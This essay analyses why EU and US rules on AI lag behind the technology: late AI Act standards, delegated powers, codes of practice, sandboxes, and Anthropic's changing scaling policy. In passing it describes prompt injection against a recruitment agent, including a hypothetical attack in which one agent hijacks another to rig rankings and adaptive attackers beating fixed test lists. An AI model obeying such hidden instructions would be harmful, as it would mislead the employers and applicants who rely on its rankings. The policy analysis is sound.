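Some of the delay comes from asking engineers to standardise things nobody yet knows how to do. Smith points out in a newsletter article on the late European standards that the AI Act calls for standards in areas with "no existing state of the art". The AI committee could not choose among working designs, as a committee for electrical plugs can, because nobody had built a chatbot that reliably ignores hidden instructions.

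The legal demands on a harmonised standard also make it harder to write. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said it checks that a draft is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices and that its tests are reproducible. These demands are reasonable, because a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the law. But the result of a prompt injection test depends on how persistent the attacker is, so writing a reproducible test requires settling a research question first.

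The Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each should cover. It also decided that an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, could not meet the Act's rules on quality management, because its concept of risk was too different and it had a different overall aim. The European committee therefore had to write its own standard, EN 18286.

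A faster procedure would do little to fill gaps in knowledge. It might produce a worse standard if the committee had to set requirements before anyone had tested them.

### Agreement and procedure

Agreeing on a standard takes longer when many people have to consent. The joint committee on AI, JTC 21, had around 200 registered participants from 22 European countries at its November 2025 meeting, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), co-produced by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). The group writing the risk management standard was working through more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of its text. Many of these requests may have improved the draft, but each one had to be read and answered.

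Procedure causes delays even when the drafters agree. The working group on EN 18286 unanimously agreed on its draft on 14 October 2025 (ETUC, November edition). The public enquiry ran until 22 January 2026, CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, exactly a year after the working group agreed. Some of that year was spent answering comments from the enquiry, which is useful work. The rest was spent on the formal steps needed to give the text legal force.

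The cybersecurity draft had more problems. It was already more than two months late in November 2025, when the newsletter reported that the working group had sent it to the Commission for a preview. By the December edition, the Commission had listed improvements the draft needed before it could confer a presumption of conformity, and the drafters had begun what ETUC calls "a comprehensive redrafting exercise". They planned to issue a new version before Christmas and settle the comments by the end of January, but the enquiry opened more than three months after that.

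The Commission's review doesn't deserve all the blame for the delay. If the Commission had waited for the finished standard, it might have refused to cite the text, and the drafters would have had to reopen it much later. The Commission told the Ombudsman that finding problems early helps to avoid rejections.

Smith's list of older cases suggests that these delays have little to do with how fast AI changes. A revision of the European cement standard has been under way for over a decade. Makers of radio equipment had no harmonised standards for certain cybersecurity duties until 2025, so nearly all of them had to plan for expensive outside assessments.

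### Too few experts

According to ETUC, Commission officials told JTC 21 in November 2025 that the delays were largely due to a shortage of technical expertise. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation from the committee, reports that interest in the work was high but many of the experts who joined were new to drafting standards. Researchers who know how to attack a language model may never have written a requirement that an assessor can check, while experienced drafters may be unfamiliar with threats such as data poisoning.

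The shortage also delays some work. On 30 September 2025, the Technical Board of CEN and CENELEC stopped registering new AI projects that were not directly linked to the Commission's request, until the requested standards had been through public enquiry. A separate standard on securing AI agents, if proposed that autumn, would probably have had to wait too. The risk management group likewise set aside its early work on a catalogue of risks to finish the main standard sooner.

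### Do companies slow the work down?

Companies have an interest in what the standards require. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that of 143 members of the committee JTC 21, 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55% (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*). The Commission, however, cites a survey by the committee's own task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half.

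The two counts may differ because some people who call themselves independent are consultants, or because not everyone answered the survey. Outsiders cannot easily check, because the committee's online list of members does not show their employers, and the Commission says it holds no official statistics on the interests they represent.

Neither count shows that companies slowed the work. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation often ends up serving the firms it regulates, because they have more at stake than scattered consumers and so try harder to influence it. Carvão and colleagues add that firms can gain this influence through expertise, without corruption. That is a danger in a committee short of experts, because companies employ many of the people who know how the systems work. But company influence doesn't necessarily cause delay, since a company may prefer a weak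 standard soon to a strong one later.

The Commission defends industry's role on similar grounds, saying that companies are the main users of harmonised standards and want the legal certainty they bring. A recruitment firm that has to comply by a fixed date benefits from having the standard well before then. But if the law cannot take effect until the standard is ready, the firm benefits from delay, because it has no duty to comply in the meantime.

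AI companies disagree about regulation. OpenAI asked California for a stronger law after its own security incidents, while Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice.

### Standards due after the law

The Commission asked for the AI Act's standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was published, and set a deadline of April 2025. Starting early was sensible, but the committee had to begin work while legislators were still changing the text the standards were meant to support. When the deadline passed, the Commission issued a new request with a deadline of August 2026.

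The new deadline fell in the same month that the high-risk duties were due to start. Even if the committee had met it, companies would have had no time to read the standards, change their systems and check the results. In September 2025 the committee told the Council it expected to deliver the first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026, so some were likely to arrive after the start date of the duties they explained.

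### A fast track and a revolt

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on emergency measures. They allowed drafts to skip the final vote after a positive enquiry, and asked JTC 21 to hand six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts already active in the work. The wider working groups would then receive the drafts "for information and final comments". The aim was to have the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026.

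In *European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts*, Bertuzzi (2025) called the decision unprecedented and reported that the specialists doing the work strongly opposed it. MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reports that the leaders of several AI standards asked to return to the usual process. They argued that the decision broke the organisations' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation.

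CEN-CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that anyone with an interest could still comment during the public enquiry. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), the law firm CMS's summary of the dispute, reports that supporters considered this a fair balance between urgency and openness. The chair of JTC 21 later took the experts' concerns into account when drawing up a plan to carry out the decision.

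A small group works faster because it has fewer people to persuade, but the critics had a good point that the people left out keep their objections. If they raise them at the enquiry, the draft may fail the vote. If it passes, their comments are left for the next version, and companies spend money meeting requirements that may soon change. For this reason, CMS advised its clients to expect late changes.

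The fast track does not seem to have met its target. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, lists EN 18286 as published and the standards on risk management, trustworthiness and cybersecurity as still under development. The cybersecurity standard was probably not among the six drafts, which CMS says dealt with trustworthiness, datasets and bias. EN 18286 did not need the small group either. Its own working group agreed on the draft the day the boards' three-day meeting began. But EN 18286 covers quality management, a much older subject than prompt injection, so its success doesn't prove that ordinary consensus would have been quick enough for the other standards.

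### Should the law wait for its standards?

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed, as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, to link the start of the high-risk duties to the standards. Once the Commission decided that the standards and other compliance tools were available, the duties would start within six or 12 months, depending on the type of system.

This would have spared the recruitment firm from complying with a duty before anyone had explained it. But the firm could not have budgeted for a known date, and companies that disliked the duties would have had a reason to slow down the committee. The Council and the European Parliament both rejected the link and chose fixed dates, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports.

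The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed the duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for systems on the Annex III list and by a year for AI in regulated products. The recitals cite the "delayed preparation of standards" as well as the late creation of national authorities and conformity assessment arrangements. Having the standards ready on time would therefore not have solved the whole problem, because some countries would still have lacked an enforcement authority.

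The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, three days after publication. A company that had prepared for the August deadline could be certain only in the final week that it no longer applied, although the political outcome had been clear for longer. Clancy (2026) reported that June, in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, that banks were among those that welcomed the "breather".

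The fixed dates also have a weakness, because the duties will now start whether or not the standards are ready, as the law firm Paul Weiss points out. If the cybersecurity standard comes out on 12 January 2027 and the Commission takes about three months to cite it, as it did for EN 18286, the standard will have full legal effect by mid-April. Companies would then have seven and a half months to redesign and test a system before December. Another delay like the last one would use up all of that time.

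### The first citation

In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) said that the quality management standard "changes everything" and called it the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. The Commission had not yet cited the standard, so complying with it gave companies no presumption of conformity. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission cited it in an implementing decision that took effect on 14 October 2026.

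EN 18286 was a modest result for more than three years of work. It mainly supports Article 17 of the EU AI Act, which covers quality management, so providers were still waiting for the standard on protecting AI systems from attacks.

The delay has also revived arguments about who should write these rules. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* quotes academics who saw the missed August deadline as an opportunity for the Commission to issue its own specifications after a more open debate. The Commission had told the Ombudsman that it was not planning to, though it was "concerned by the delay" and might publish guidance to fill the gaps.

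### Is the lag overstated?

General law applies to AI while specialised rules are still being prepared, so AI is less lawless than the dates make it look. Fifteen US attorneys general wrote to OpenAI less than two weeks after it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, and California sued within four months. No standard in the table was developed that quickly. Much old security advice, such as limiting what a program can access, also remains sound.

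Early rules can also be wrong. Carvão and colleagues warn that detailed requirements for a new technology may fix early assumptions into law. For example, the AI Act's original definition of a safety component was so unclear that too many systems could have been classed as high-risk. Legislators narrowed it in July 2026, before the high-risk duties applied to anyone, so the delay spared companies the cost of complying with a mistaken rule in force.

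Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, goes further and argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. On this view, the late standards are a symptom of overregulation, and the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes while Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". Delaying an excessive duty does not make it less demanding. This objection is serious, but it is weaker for security than for some other duties, because a recruitment system that an applicant can manipulate is a bad product even without a law.

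General law has limits too, as the same regulation shows. It bans AI systems that are made to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or that foreseeably produce them and lack adequate safeguards. According to its recitals, such conduct may already break other laws, including criminal law, but legislators still saw an urgent need for an explicit ban. The lag between technology and rules can be short when the harm is plain and few people defend the product. The Council and the Parliament put forward this ban in March 2026, and it took effect about nine months later, on 2 December.

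Such clear cases are rare in AI security. Theft, poisoning and prompt injection are mostly invisible to the public, and experts still disagree about what companies should have to do about them. Waiting for better knowledge is often reasonable when a mistake can be corrected, as when a shop's chatbot approves a false refund. Waiting is much riskier with model weights, because a court can punish a careless company after a theft but cannot get the copies back.

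## Which legal tools let rules change without a new law?

Legislators can write a law so that its requirements change without another vote. They can state a broad duty and leave regulators and courts to apply it, let an agency change certain details, rely on standards or codes that others write, or schedule reviews. AI laws use all of these tools. Judging by their record so far, none would quickly produce a clear, binding duty to resist a new kind of attack.

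### Broad duties that grow with knowledge

An open-ended legal duty can become stricter while its wording stays the same. The EU's AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity for high-risk systems. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that, under one of the Act's recitals, providers should judge what is appropriate by the state of the art. If somebody invents a reliable defence against prompt injection in 2029, a recruitment firm that leaves it out of its AI system in 2030 could be in breach, even though the same system complied in 2028.

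Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that general law ages better than rules for particular technologies. Old doctrines such as negligence, fraud and trespass are about how people treat one another, so they still apply when technology changes. A legislature that writes a detailed AI statute has to guess which products and harms will matter, and much of the knowledge it needs is scattered among developers and users or does not exist yet. A court, by contrast, considers a single dispute that has already happened, with known facts and two opposing sides that each have a reason to argue well.

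Detailed rules are also hard to revise. American agencies have to produce so much analysis and prepare for so many legal challenges that Dickinson thinks they increasingly avoid formal rulemaking and issue informal guidance instead, which gets less public scrutiny. The biggest technology companies are also likely to shape any detailed rules meant to restrain them. Dickinson therefore wants new technology to be legal by default, with courts dealing with harm once it occurs.

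The usual objection to a broad duty is that firms cannot use it to plan, and Dickinson partly agrees. Most drivers prefer a posted speed limit to a ban on "unreasonable" speed, which Montana tried from 1995 to 1998. A speed limit takes more work to write, but the lawmaker does that work once. A duty of "appropriate" security leaves every recruitment firm to pay its own lawyers and engineers to work out what the duty requires. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no adopted standard, guideline or court ruling that explains even what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is. The threat of a lawsuit encourages firms to take care in advance, but they can only prepare for what they expect a court to demand.

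Dickinson's main example also shows how broad wording can go wrong. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 to catch hackers who broke into government computers, and in 1996 extended it to practically every computer on the internet. The Act made it an offence to "exceed authorized access". Once office workers had computers, prosecutors and employers could argue that this covered employees who read personal email against company policy. The Supreme Court did not reject that reading until 2021, ruling six to three in the case of a police officer who had looked up a licence plate for private reasons.

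Dickinson blames the trouble on legislating for a new technology, but the vague phrase caused at least as much of it. A broad duty will probably last better if it describes a harm rather than a way of using a machine, because ordinary people may soon be using the machine that way too. The AI Act's duty to withstand outsiders who try to alter a system's performance is closer to describing a harm.

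Broad laws have been applied to AI quickly, but it has taken longer to establish what they require. California sued OpenAI 118 days after the company disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. No court has yet decided what the state's general laws require of a lab that tests dangerous models.

### The 10²⁵ threshold

A delegated power lets an agency change specified parts of a law. The European Commission can use one to change the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ training operations.

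Progress can make the threshold of 10²⁵ operations too low or too high. As chips become cheaper, more companies can afford that much computation, so models well behind the leading ones exceed the threshold. Better training methods let capable models stay below it. For example, if a model needed 3 × 10²⁵ operations and a new method does the same job with a fifth of the computation, an equally capable successor needs only 6 × 10²⁴, and the presumption doesn't apply to it. If someone notices that model, the Commission can still designate it individually, including after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.

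The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, including better algorithms and more efficient hardware. According to the European Commission's *Article 97* summary, the Commission consults experts from every member state, adopts a "delegated act" and notifies the European Parliament and the Council. The change takes effect if neither objects within three months. Either can extend this period by three months, or both can end it early by saying they will not object.

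In practice, the Commission has been much slower than this procedure allows:

- In July 2025, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, it planned to brief governments that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local firms. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, was among the experts who supported a revision.
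- In February 2026 an internal note put a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, as LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports.
- In April the Commission had still not committed itself to a change, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.
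- On 27 July the consolidated text, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, still had 10²⁵.

The legal procedure cannot explain why a year has passed without a change, because the waiting period is three to six months and starts only when the Commission acts. Choosing a new threshold is harder, because a higher one would free some companies from their duties and any change would upset companies that planned around the old one. The Commission also has no deadline, since it decides for itself when an amendment has become "necessary".

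The power is also narrow. Article 97 lists the provisions that the Commission can amend in this way, and the list excludes Article 15, on the security of high-risk systems, and Article 55, on the largest models. So the Commission cannot add prompt injection to the Act's list of attacks. It can amend the technical documentation requirements, which might at least make providers record how they tested for a new attack.

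Legislators are wary of giving the Commission more power to change the rules. The Commission had proposed deciding for itself when the high-risk duties would start, subject to latest possible dates that a presentation to the Council of the EU described as a safeguard. Legislators rejected that plan and kept only the dates. They did agree to let the Commission limit the Act's duties where a law on a particular product already has equivalent AI requirements, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Commission cannot use that power to create new duties.

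California's SB 53 requires state officials to review its main definitions every year. But they can only recommend changes, which the legislature must then pass like any other law.

### A code in under a year

A law can also leave its details to documents that are easier to replace. EU product law has relied on harmonised standards since 1985, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025). In principle, engineers can revise a standard without any change to the law. But the Commission cites a specific edition of each standard, so a revised edition carries no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it.

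Codes of practice have been faster than harmonised standards. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice came out less than a year after the AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, while the first harmonised standard took more than three years. The Code needed no vote by national standards bodies and no citation in the *Official Journal*, and its independent drafters did not need every company's agreement.

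Most of the relevant providers have signed the voluntary code, according to the European Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. A separate code on telling users about AI-generated content has more than 180 signatories, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Companies have reason to sign because the underlying duty applies anyway, and following the code gives them a better idea of what will satisfy the regulator.

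The speed made the rules less clear. Companies got the Code less than a month before the duties on their models began. On 18 July 2025, about two weeks before the duties began, the Commission published guidelines on which models they covered, as Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) reported. The Code itself also needed explaining. The European Commission's October 2026 report on one commitment, on responsibility for risk, interprets it as a lawyer would a statute, using the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding law and the commitment's purpose, and adds a checklist.

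A code is also weaker in law than a standard because, as the European Parliament notes, it gives no presumption of conformity. The Act allows the Commission to formally approve a code and give it general validity across the EU, but the Commission gave secondary legislation on codes a lower priority for 2026.

### When companies write their own test

Relying on outside documents works only if somebody writes them. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that companies are now setting the standards for their own products. When a law requires "appropriate" robustness and leaves the meaning to a standard that is late, the provider still has to show that its system complies, so it chooses a test and a pass mark and records both. If the system later causes harm, a court or regulator has little else to measure it against, so the company's records start to define what the law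 requires.

This can easily happen in security. The recruitment firm could try 50 hidden instructions from a public list, block 49 of them and record a success rate of 98%. An inspector who had no other test might accept the figure. But *BrowseSafe++* showed that an agent can stop nearly all fixed attacks and still lose most of the time to an attacker who learns from each failure. The firm might have picked the public list without any dishonest intent, because it was cheap and other firms used it.

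Just Security cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as an example of what can happen without an outside benchmark. The tax authority used an algorithm to flag suspicious claims and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud, disproportionately those with immigrant backgrounds. No published limit on errors required the authority to stop. The case is good evidence that the lack of a benchmark can do harm, but a public body ran the system, so the fault was not a company's alone. A limit would have helped only if someone had counted the errors and compared them with it.

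Agencies can issue guidelines to fill in details that a law leaves out, but those guidelines can become outdated too. The American ban on discriminatory hiring did not define a fair test, so in 1978 federal agencies issued guidelines on how to compare pass rates between groups and prove that a test predicts performance. They wrote the guidelines for pencil-and-paper tests. Nobody has produced an equivalent for AI hiring tools, so the companies that run them are again deciding what counts as fair. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act left so much to later regulations that critics said they could not tell what it would require, which contributed to the bill's failure in 2025.

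Just Security concludes from these cases that the law relied on technical specifications for its substance and the responsible bodies did not write them, not that the technology is outrunning the law. This is partly right. A committee could have defined an acceptable error rate for detecting benefit fraud years ago. But the pace of the technology still matters, because nobody has a settled way to measure resistance to prompt injection.

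Regulators can respond by running their own tests. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate the largest models itself, without having to accept the company's choice of test. But its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November, three civil society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell complained that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify information such as evaluation results and how much computation a company used. A regulator that cannot check computation also has to trust companies about whether they meet the 10²⁵ threshold and are covered at all.

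The Commission has followed up its first questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Uuk writes that it now wants to know how many incidents the companies had, where these affected the EU, and how the companies changed their security afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The existing Act already allows the Commission to ask all this. However, a maker of recruitment software will normally answer to a national authority, which may have far fewer specialists than the Commission.

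AI company leaders at the G7 summit proposed a common framework in which they would share some oversight with governments. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argues that the G7 should accept, on condition that governments and civil society join the standards process and that the results are enforceable. This would use the companies' knowledge without letting them write the standards alone. It would not be fast, though, because every added party needs time to read drafts and object.

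Companies that write their own test also risk having a court reject it later. Just Security acknowledges this, but argues that they also gain the advantage of defining compliance. It proposes that lawyers and engineers draft each provision together and that research funders pay for concepts both can use, though it accepts that neither would close the gap alone. Joint drafting would have caught some vague sentences, but it could not have supplied a measurement that doesn't exist yet.

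### Dates for a second look

A review clause requires someone to reconsider a law on a schedule. Under the AI Act, the European Commission must check every year whether the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices need changing, and it has adopted its first such report. By 2 August 2028 it must also examine wider matters, including supervision and whether the high-risk list needs new subject areas, according to the Commission's *Article 112* page. A full evaluation is due by 2 August 2029, with a proposal to amend the Act "where appropriate", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

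The yearly check covers who has duties and which practices are illegal. It does not cover the list of attacks in Article 15(5), so adding prompt injection to that list could wait until the 2029 evaluation. A review also produces only a report, and changing the rules takes a separate step. The Commission can change the high-risk list by delegated act, but a new ban needs legislation, as the ban on sexual images did.

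A sunset clause puts more pressure on legislators to revisit a law or power, because it expires unless they renew it. The AI Act has a mild version, granting delegated powers for renewable five-year periods. The Obernolte and Trahan draft limits its override of state laws to three years, after which Congress would have to re-examine the evidence or let states regulate again.

But legislators may miss a sunset clause's deadline for reasons unrelated to the law. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expired on 30 September 2025 because Congress had not renewed it, although few members had wanted to abolish it. It stayed lapsed for about six weeks, until Congress temporarily extended it. A sunset clause on a security duty could likewise remove the duty by accident, and companies that expected the duty to lapse would have less reason to invest in meeting it.

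### Sandboxes and what they teach

A regulatory sandbox lets a firm test a new product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with relaxed rules. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority made the idea popular in 2016. The regulator let firms try financial products on a limited number of real customers, often with a restricted licence, and agreed in advance how to protect those customers. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements later found that firms raised about 15% more capital in the two years after entering this sandbox than comparable firms that had not entered.

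That is decent evidence that sandboxes help young companies. It does not show whether their products were safer or whether the regulator wrote better rules afterwards. Investors may simply have preferred firms that the regulator had already examined.

In the EU's AI sandboxes, authorities help a provider test its system and work out how the AI Act applies. A provider that follows the agreed plan in good faith is safe from fines under the Act, though it can still owe compensation to people it harms. Every EU country originally had until 2 August 2026 to get a sandbox running. The 2026 amendments moved the deadline to 2 August 2027 and gave companies with up to about 750 employees the priority access that smaller ones already had.

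Spain selected 12 high-risk systems for a sandbox pilot in 2025, and its AI supervisor later published 16 guides that drew on the work, including one on cybersecurity. This gave providers practical advice on Article 15 before the European standard was ready. The guides are not binding, and 12 systems are too few to represent every kind of high-risk AI, but the guides are the most useful thing an AI sandbox has produced for security so far. EU governments compared their experience with sandboxes at a meeting in November 2026, according to Uuk, and this may help other countries learn from such work.

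Sandboxes suit some risks better than others. A bank can learn from a few hundred customers whether people understand a new loan. But if nobody attacks a recruitment firm's system during a few months of testing, the firm learns little about determined attackers, so the authority would have to hire people to attack it. A sandbox also cannot change the rules for anyone outside it, so legislators or standards committees have to read the results and act on them.

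### If a new attack appeared today

Suppose that on 5 December 2026 researchers publish a way for one AI agent to take control of any other agent it talks to. The recruitment firm's agent answers questions from applicants' AI agents and then ranks the applicants, so a dishonest applicant could use the attack to be ranked first. The table gives rough estimates of when each tool could affect firms, assuming it takes as long as the precedent beside it did.

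| Tool | Precedent | Likely timing | What the firm would face |
|---|---|---|---|
| General law in the US | California's suit against OpenAI, 118 days after disclosure | April 2027, if somebody suffers harm | A binding duty of uncertain content |
| New EU legislation, for comparison | Digital Omnibus, about eight months; ban on sexual images, about nine | August or September 2027 | A binding and specific duty |
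| Revised code of practice | First Code, under a year after the Act came into force | Late 2027 | Nothing directly, because the Code covers large models |
| Existing duty in Article 15(5) | Start date already in law | 2 December 2027 | A binding duty of uncertain content |
| Delegated act | No change to the threshold after a year, plus at least three months for objections | March 2028 or later | At most, new documentation; the power does not cover Article 15 |
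| New harmonised standard | 29 months for prEN 18282, if it keeps to schedule; 41 months for EN 18286 | May 2029 to May 2030 | A voluntary text with legal benefits |
| Review clause | Evaluation due in August 2029, then eight months to legislate | April 2030 | A binding duty, if legislators agree |
| Sandbox | National deadline of August 2027 | No date | Advice only |

The existing duty is more useful than its place in the table suggests, because the general wording of Article 15(5) already covers the new attack. The firm would have to deal with the attack from the day the article applies. Data protection law already requires appropriate security for applicants' personal data, so the firm could be in breach before then if the attack exposed their records. For the largest models, Article 55 is already in force, and the AI Office could write to the companies this month.

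The standard is supposed to settle how much protection is enough, but it would arrive more than a year after the duty, and until then there would be no agreement. It could arrive sooner if someone else had already done the drafting. At the pace of EN 304 223, which started from the finished British code, the standard could be written and cited by early 2028, though someone would first have to know how to stop the attack.

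New legislation ranks ahead of several tools that are supposed to make it unnecessary. The comparison makes legislation look better than it is, because the Digital Omnibus mainly gave companies more time and the image ban had few opponents. A law requiring thousands of firms to buy new defences would meet far more resistance. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to publication, and at that speed a new law would arrive in 2030.

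An employer that uses the recruitment software could act before any of these bodies. Its contract could require the firm to test against the current version of a public catalogue of attacks, such as MITRE's ATLAS, so the firm would have to test for new attacks as they were added. But a rejected applicant could not enforce that contract.

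## What else has been proposed to make regulation adapt?

Economists, legislators and AI companies have proposed at least four other ways to make rules adapt. Capability triggers require safeguards once a test shows that a model has a dangerous ability. Regulatory markets let licensed private bodies write and update the tests. Adaptive speed limits cap how fast a company may scale up a technology. Incident reporting collects information about failures so that the rules can be revised in response. Parts of all four already exist for AI, mostly as voluntary practice, but the first three depend on measurements that are still unreliable.

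### Capability triggers

A capability trigger, also called an "if-then" commitment, specifies a safeguard in advance but leaves open when it will take effect. For example, a rule could say that if a model can help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, its developer must block such requests and protect the model weights from theft. Legislators wouldn't have to guess when a model will gain that ability, and developers of weaker models would have no extra work. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a cruder version, because computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

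The method needs a test with a clear result, safeguards that developers know how to build, and someone with the power to hold back a model that lacks those safeguards. So far, most of the experience with it comes from AI companies, which write their own triggers and judge whether their own models have reached them.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted safeguards into "AI Safety Levels". More capable models had to meet higher levels, with stricter measures against misuse and theft of the weights. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Anthropic (2026) writes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. California, New York and the EU, in its Code of Practice, later drew on this approach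 when they asked developers for safety frameworks.

To meet level 3 of the policy, Anthropic developed more accurate classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, and it activated that level's safeguards in May 2025. But the test results were much less clear than the company had expected. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, and those results were also ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end, so capability triggers also have trouble keeping pace with AI.

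### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published a third version of the policy, without the promise to pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original version, in which Anthropic wrote that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind. Anthropic gave as reasons for the change the unclear tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and the difficulty of meeting the highest levels alone. For instance, RAND describes its top security level as "currently not possible". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive also objected to making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

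Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that developers of a model that could greatly speed up AI research have security roughly equal to RAND's level 4. Anthropic's own plan for that stage includes ambitious security research and comprehensive logs of its AI development, but it doesn't commit the company to reaching level 4.

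Under the policy, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in only two situations. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risks, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Anthropic therefore promises no delay if it is in a close race with one careless competitor.

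Adaptable rules can therefore become looser as well as stricter, and Anthropic had loosened its policy before. In May 2025, the company widened an exemption in its level 3 security standard, the same month it activated that level, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). The standard had already excluded attacks by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and after the change it excluded attacks by all sophisticated insiders.

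Other changes made the policy stricter. In April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, gained the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic (2026) had issued nine versions of the policy by July, five of them that year. No legislature revises its laws that often, but Anthropic's chief executive helps propose each change and the company's own board approves it.

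Anthropic has since voluntarily put off training its next model by at least six weeks and postponed some launches, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 (IANS, *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, 2026). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the reason was that the classifiers against misuse were not good enough for more capable models. He also said the delay could continue if progress by January was unsatisfactory. This is some evidence that a company will hold back a model without a binding trigger, although the company also decides when the delay ends.

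### Could a law hold the trigger in place?

A company that can change the trigger for its own safeguard has the most reason to do so just when the safeguard becomes expensive. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that, after the February change, some outsiders concluded that AI companies' safety commitments were worthless.

A law could deal with much of this objection. Legislators would define the ability, and a regulator would judge the test results. Domestic rivals would face the same duty, which would weaken Anthropic's argument about competition. Anthropic's policy also favours having outside bodies decide which developers must make a safety case and whether the case is good enough.

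Existing rules only partly solve this problem. California's SB 53 holds a developer only to its own published framework, and the June 2026 executive order provides only a voluntary review for models that reach its threshold.

A law would have to specify what happens when test results are ambiguous, because it wouldn't make the tests clearer. Anthropic writes that it applied the stricter safeguards in such cases. Legislators could make that compulsory unless the developer shows that its model lacks the ability being tested. Some developers would then pay for safeguards they didn't need, because it is hard to prove that a model can't do something. The expense seems justified for protecting model weights, because a theft can't be undone.

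### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes that the government decide what outcome it wants and license private regulators to achieve it. AI companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but they could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheap and effective methods, while the government would check their results and could withdraw their licences.

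The government changes the outcome it requires when its goals change, and the private regulators change their tests whenever they learn of a new attack. A private regulator could start testing the recruitment firm's agent against a new attack within weeks, whereas a new harmonised standard would probably take more than two years.

The scheme needs an outcome that the government can measure and enough competent private regulators to compete, and both are in short supply. When Anthropic designed its system of outside reviews, it noted that there were "no well-established organizations or procedures for this sort of practice". Johnson reports that the company has since given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. This should at least give evaluators more experience.

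### How SB 813 changed

California's SB 813 began as a bold version of this idea. Under the March 2025 text, the state attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have given civil immunity for harms caused by those models and applications, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). The law firm Pillsbury described this "certification shield" as a defence against certain civil claims.

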